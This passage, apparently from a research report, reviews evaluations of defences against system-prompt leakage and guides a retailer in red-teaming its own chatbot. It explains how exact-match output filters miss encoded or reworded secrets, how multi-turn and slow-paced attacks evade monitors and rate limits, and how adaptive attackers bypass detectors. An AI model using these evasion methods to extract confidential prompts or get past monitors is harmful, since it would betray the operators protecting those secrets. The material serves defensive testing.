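| Full combination | All the defences work together | No leaks in 500 rounds |
| Combination without the output filter | The other defences work together | 23 leaks in 5,000 attempts, none scoring above 0.10 |

The defences that broke usually did so suddenly. In the first test, the sandwich defence leaked in one attempt in 250 (0.4%), and the leak scored only 0.05. Over 277 rounds, the rate rose to 3.8% and the top score to 0.95. A short test would have made this defence look nearly perfect. The exact order of the weaker defences is less informative, since each result seems to come from a single run, and the gap between rounds 39 and 49 could easily be luck.

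Deep and colleagues also ran the output filter and the full combination three times each for 500 rounds, and again recorded no leaks. They report a total of 15,000 attempts, but six runs of 5,000 attempts would make 30,000, so 15,000 may be the number for each configuration.

The 23 leaks in the test without the filter were minor. None of the replies contained a complete secret in plain text, since a single one would have scored 0.30. They can only have revealed the bot's name or a phrase or two from the prompt. In this one run, then, the remaining defences did much better together than any of them did alone.

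### What the zero measures

The filter and the scoring program both searched for exact text, so an encoded or reworded secret would have passed the filter and scored zero. If the filter blocked everything the program counted, the score had to be zero whatever the attacker did, and the 15,000 attempts mainly showed that the filter's code worked. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest adding a second evaluator that can recognise reworded leaks.

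The same score also guided the attacker. An attempt that produced an encoded secret would have looked like a failure, so the attacker had little reason to build on it. With the filter on, every attempt scored zero, and the attacker could learn only from the wording of the replies. This meant it could adapt to the model but was poorly equipped to adapt to the filter. Deep and colleagues also describe attempts, apparently against other defences, that gained information from changes in the model's refusals. The scoring program could not count those as leaks either.

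The output-filter test by Nayan and colleagues shows how much a filter's apparent success depends on the way leaks are scored. In one attack on Falcon3, the attacker's reconstruction matched the real prompt exactly in only 4% of cases, but its average overlap in wording was 0.64, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Judged by exact matches alone, the filter would seem to have almost solved the problem.

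The Swept AI study has other gaps. Its attacker did not build up an attack over several messages in one conversation, and Deep and colleagues say such attacks may pose additional risks. They also tested no harmless traffic, so a filter that blocked every reply would have done just as well.

Swept AI sells testing, and the paper recommends the company's product by name. The company benefits from the finding that short tests mislead, though Nasr and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about weak tests. The commercial interest casts less doubt on the filter result, because anyone can write such a filter in a few lines of code.

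### Other adaptive tests

Two earlier contests tested output filtering against attackers who adapt, although Deep and colleagues write that nobody had done so before them. Both contests counted an attack as successful if the attacker could state the secret, regardless of how the model had disclosed it.

*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which teams built defences and then attacked each other's. A defence could include a system prompt, a program that edited the model's output and a second language model that did the same. The organisers accepted 44 defences after checking that the chatbots were still useful. Some of the best defences removed the secret even if the model had changed its capitalisation or encoded it in a common format. Attackers broke all 44 at least once, although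 only 4% of their 137,063 chats succeeded.

*Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) used an online game in which players try to get a password out of a chatbot. The hardest level combined a search for the password with a language-model check and a long defensive prompt. Between 2.9% and 6.4% of the players who reached that level beat it, depending on the type of chatbot. They were strong players who had already beaten the other levels. Pfister and colleagues work at Lakera, the security company that runs the game.

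Both contests used models from 2024 or earlier, so the rates may be different today.

Nasr and colleagues tested four detectors that look for injected instructions. Their automated search got past three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. The search had access to each detector's confidence score, which a chatbot's user normally can't see. These detectors look for attacks rather than leaks, so the percentages do not predict how often an output monitor would miss a secret. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a similar study by Zhan and colleagues, in which adaptive attacks got past each of eight defences more than half the time.

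*GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports a better result for its own guardrail, which checks both inputs and outputs. Known injection patterns did not reliably manipulate the input check. When an attacker reworded prompts to look less like the guardrail's stored examples, overall detection improved, possibly because the rewording also weakened the attacks' disguise. However, the rewording targeted only one part of the guardrail, and Nasr and colleagues would expect a convincing test to attack the whole system.

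| Evaluation | Attacker | What counted as success | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep and colleagues | Program, up to 500 rounds | Exact text in the reply | No leaks past the output filter |
| Debenedetti and colleagues | 65 teams | Submitting the correct secret | All 44 defences broken |
| Pfister and colleagues | Thousands of players | Entering the correct password | 2.9% to 6.4% of players beat the hardest level |
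| Nasr and colleagues | Programs and over 500 people | Achieving the attack's goal | All 12 defences bypassed, most over 90% of the time |
| *GuardrailAgent* | Program and known injection patterns | Avoiding detection or manipulating the check | Detection stayed strong |

The evaluations disagree less than the last column suggests, because they counted different things. Pfister and colleagues counted individual players, most of whom failed, whereas Debenedetti and colleagues counted defences and treated a defence as broken if any team succeeded against it. The second count matters more to an operator protecting a key, because one successful attacker can publish the key or the method.

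In most of these studies, defences look much weaker when attackers can persist. The evidence on combining defences is mixed. Combining them clearly helped in Deep and colleagues' study. In a replay of attacks from the password game, only 14.5% of the attacks were blocked by each of the three basic defences, so each defence caught some that the others missed. But Nasr and colleagues still got past combinations of detectors.

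The results differ most clearly on output filters, probably because the tests were scored differently. Some attackers got past the filters in tests that counted disguised secrets as leaks.

### Setting up a safe test

An operator should test only its own system, and preferably a separate copy. The retailer's copy would contain invented customers, keys that don't work and a made-up discount cap, so that a successful attack harms nobody. If the retailer uses another company's model, it should also check that the company permits this kind of testing.

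Each kind of protected data needs its own planted secret, because a monitor that catches every leaked key may still miss reworded rules. The retailer should also change the secrets between runs. Otherwise, an attacker that learned a secret in one run can repeat it in the next, and the test will wrongly count the repetition as a new leak.

### Scoring leaks independently

The contests suggest scoring a test by whether someone who has seen only the application's output can state the secret. For a key, that means recovering every character. For the discount cap, the retailer could pick one of 20 plausible values at random for each session and have a judge name it from the transcript. A judge who guesses at random will be right 5% of the time, so a clearly higher rate reveals a leak even if no reply quotes the prompt.

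The judge can be a person or a language model, but it should not be the model the monitor uses, since the judge and the monitor would then make the same mistakes. Nasr and colleagues warn that attacks can also fool automated judges, and they checked their own successful attacks by hand. The retailer should do the same, and also read a sample of the supposedly clean sessions.

The test should save each output both before and after the monitor acts. A secret that appears only in the earlier version is a leak the monitor caught. Without that version, the retailer can't tell whether the monitor caught the leaks or the model never disclosed anything.

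### Choosing the attacker and the number of attempts

The attacker in a test should know how the monitor works. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, one of which relies on a hidden second run of the model. They got past that defence 76% of the time without using any knowledge of its design, and 95% of the time with full knowledge. Human attackers are useful as well as automated ones. On a subset of the tests, human attackers collectively succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. Automated attackers have probably improved since 2025, but a program and a few determined colleagues are still likely to find different weaknesses.

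The retailer also knows the secrets, so it can recognise progress that a real attacker would overlook. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* used this kind of knowledge to test AREA, a defence that strengthens the model's attention to its confidentiality instruction. An attacker guided only by the replies made slow progress. When the researchers instead selected attempts by comparing the replies with the real prompt, average similarity reached about 0.67 after 90 iterations. The late leaks were mostly paraphrases, which an exact-match score would have missed. Selecting attempts this way gives a pessimistic estimate, which is useful when leaking the secret would do serious harm.

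Deep and colleagues warn against relying on tests of fewer than 50 to 100 rounds, but the sandwich defence lasted 277 rounds, or about 2,770 attempts. If the retailer limited each account to 50 messages a day, an attacker would need about eight weeks to make that many attempts with one account, but only a day with 56. A monitor for a valuable key should therefore be tested against thousands of attempts.

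Usage limits can also distort a test. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) first measured block rates of 98% to 100% for two sets of defences, mostly on simulated applications. The rates were high because the test had exceeded a limit of five requests per second. When requests were sent more slowly, one set blocked nothing and the other blocked 10% of the original attacks and 2% of reworded ones. The limit is a legitimate defence, but an attacker can stay under it by sending requests slowly, so the retailer should report results with and without it.

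### Whole sessions, every route and harmless traffic

The scorer should read whole chats rather than single messages. In the contest that Debenedetti and colleagues describe, 32% of successful chats had more than one message from the attacker, compared with about 18% of unsuccessful ones. A few attackers extracted a secret over several chats, so the scorer should also read an account's sessions together.

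Testing whole sessions can also show how useful defences that act over time are. In a simulation by Pfister and colleagues, ending a session after three flagged messages stopped 75% of the attacks that had got past every individual check, but it also interrupted some legitimate sessions.

The scorer has to check every kind of output, in every language the chatbot can write. A test that covered only English chat replies would have missed both the leaks through image addresses in Copilot and the translations that got past the five-word filter.

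The test should run harmless sessions alongside the attacks, and the choice of harmless examples affects the results. Pfister and colleagues used 1,000 general prompts and 60 legitimate ones written to resemble attacks, and most defences had very different false-positive rates on the two sets. Defensive prompts also shortened replies without blocking anything, so the retailer should measure answer quality as well as the number of refusals.

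LeakBench, a benchmark from the same project as AREA, has about 5,000 harmless questions written for 50 realistic system prompts. With PromptKeeper, answers scored between 4.0 and 5.6 out of 10 for quality, depending on the model, and with several defences that only add text to the prompt they scored 6.0 to 7.6. Ordinary answers varied more than PromptKeeper's likelihood test assumes, so it flagged too many of them. The retailer can check for such false alarms in advance by testing with questions its own customers ask.

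### Reporting uncertainty and repeating the test

Every rate should be reported with the number of cases it is based on. Maiorano found that rewording reduced a keyword filter's block rate on prompt-extraction attempts from 25% to zero. The 25% was two of eight attempts, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 59%. The filter was clearly fragile, but the size of the drop is very uncertain.

In an adaptive test, the attempts within a run also depend on each other, so it is often better to count independent runs than attempts as the sample size. Deep and colleagues found no leaks in six runs with an output filter. By the same calculation as for false-positive rates, that result can't rule out a leak in more than a third of future runs. This hardly matters for exact copies, because the filter's code determines the result. Disguised leaks depend on what the attacker happens to discover, so the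 retailer would need about 300 clean runs to show that fewer than 1% of runs produce one.

The retailer should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the prompt, the tools or the monitor. In the undefended version of the Swept AI test, GPT-5.4 leaked in 49% of attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 23%. A new model may also leak in a different form. GPT-5 mini, for example, reworded prompts that GPT-4.1 mini usually copied.

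Rerunning saved attacks from earlier tests is a quick way to check that an update has not reopened an old gap. It can't replace a new test with an adaptive attacker, because a team that keeps fixing the monitor against the same attacks will eventually pass the test without making the monitor much safer. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public test sets were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.
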